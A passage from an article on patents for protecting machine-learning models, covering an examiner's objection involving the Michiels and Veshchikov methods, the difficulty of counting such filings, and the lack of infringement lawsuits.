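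Irdeto objected that Michiels identifies a model after it has been stolen, while Veshchikov's system watches for attacks during operation. The examiner replied that a specialist would have reason to combine the two methods because they protect a model at different stages. Irdeto's point about Michiels is reasonable, since that method tests a suspected copy with prepared inputs and does not sort ordinary users' queries. But Veshchikov already describes detecting an attack from a sudden rise in disagreement among several models and limiting the user's queries in response.

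A research paper would have blocked Irdeto just as well and for less money, as FACER blocked Bosch. However, only a granted patent also lets its owner demand a licence.

### Filing counts and lawsuits

No reliable count of patents on model protection appears to exist, and the subject has no patent class of its own. Siemens's key method is classified under adaptive control, data security, neural networks and cryptography. The smoothing patent by Cohen and colleagues is classified under pattern recognition, machine learning and image analysis. A search limited to security classes would miss the smoothing patent, and a search of all neural network patents would return thousands of unrelated inventions.

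Counting documents also overstates the number of inventions. *Machine Learning Model Protection* was published in European, Chinese and American versions. AIShield's figure of more than 45 patents may likewise include several patents from the same family.

Nobody appears to have sued for infringement of any of the patents compared here. An owner cannot sue until a patent office grants the patent, and the table shows grants for only two of the six filings. The granted US patents are recent, dating from 2023 and 2025. The lack of lawsuits therefore does not show that competitors avoid these methods, and no court has tested whether the claims would hold.
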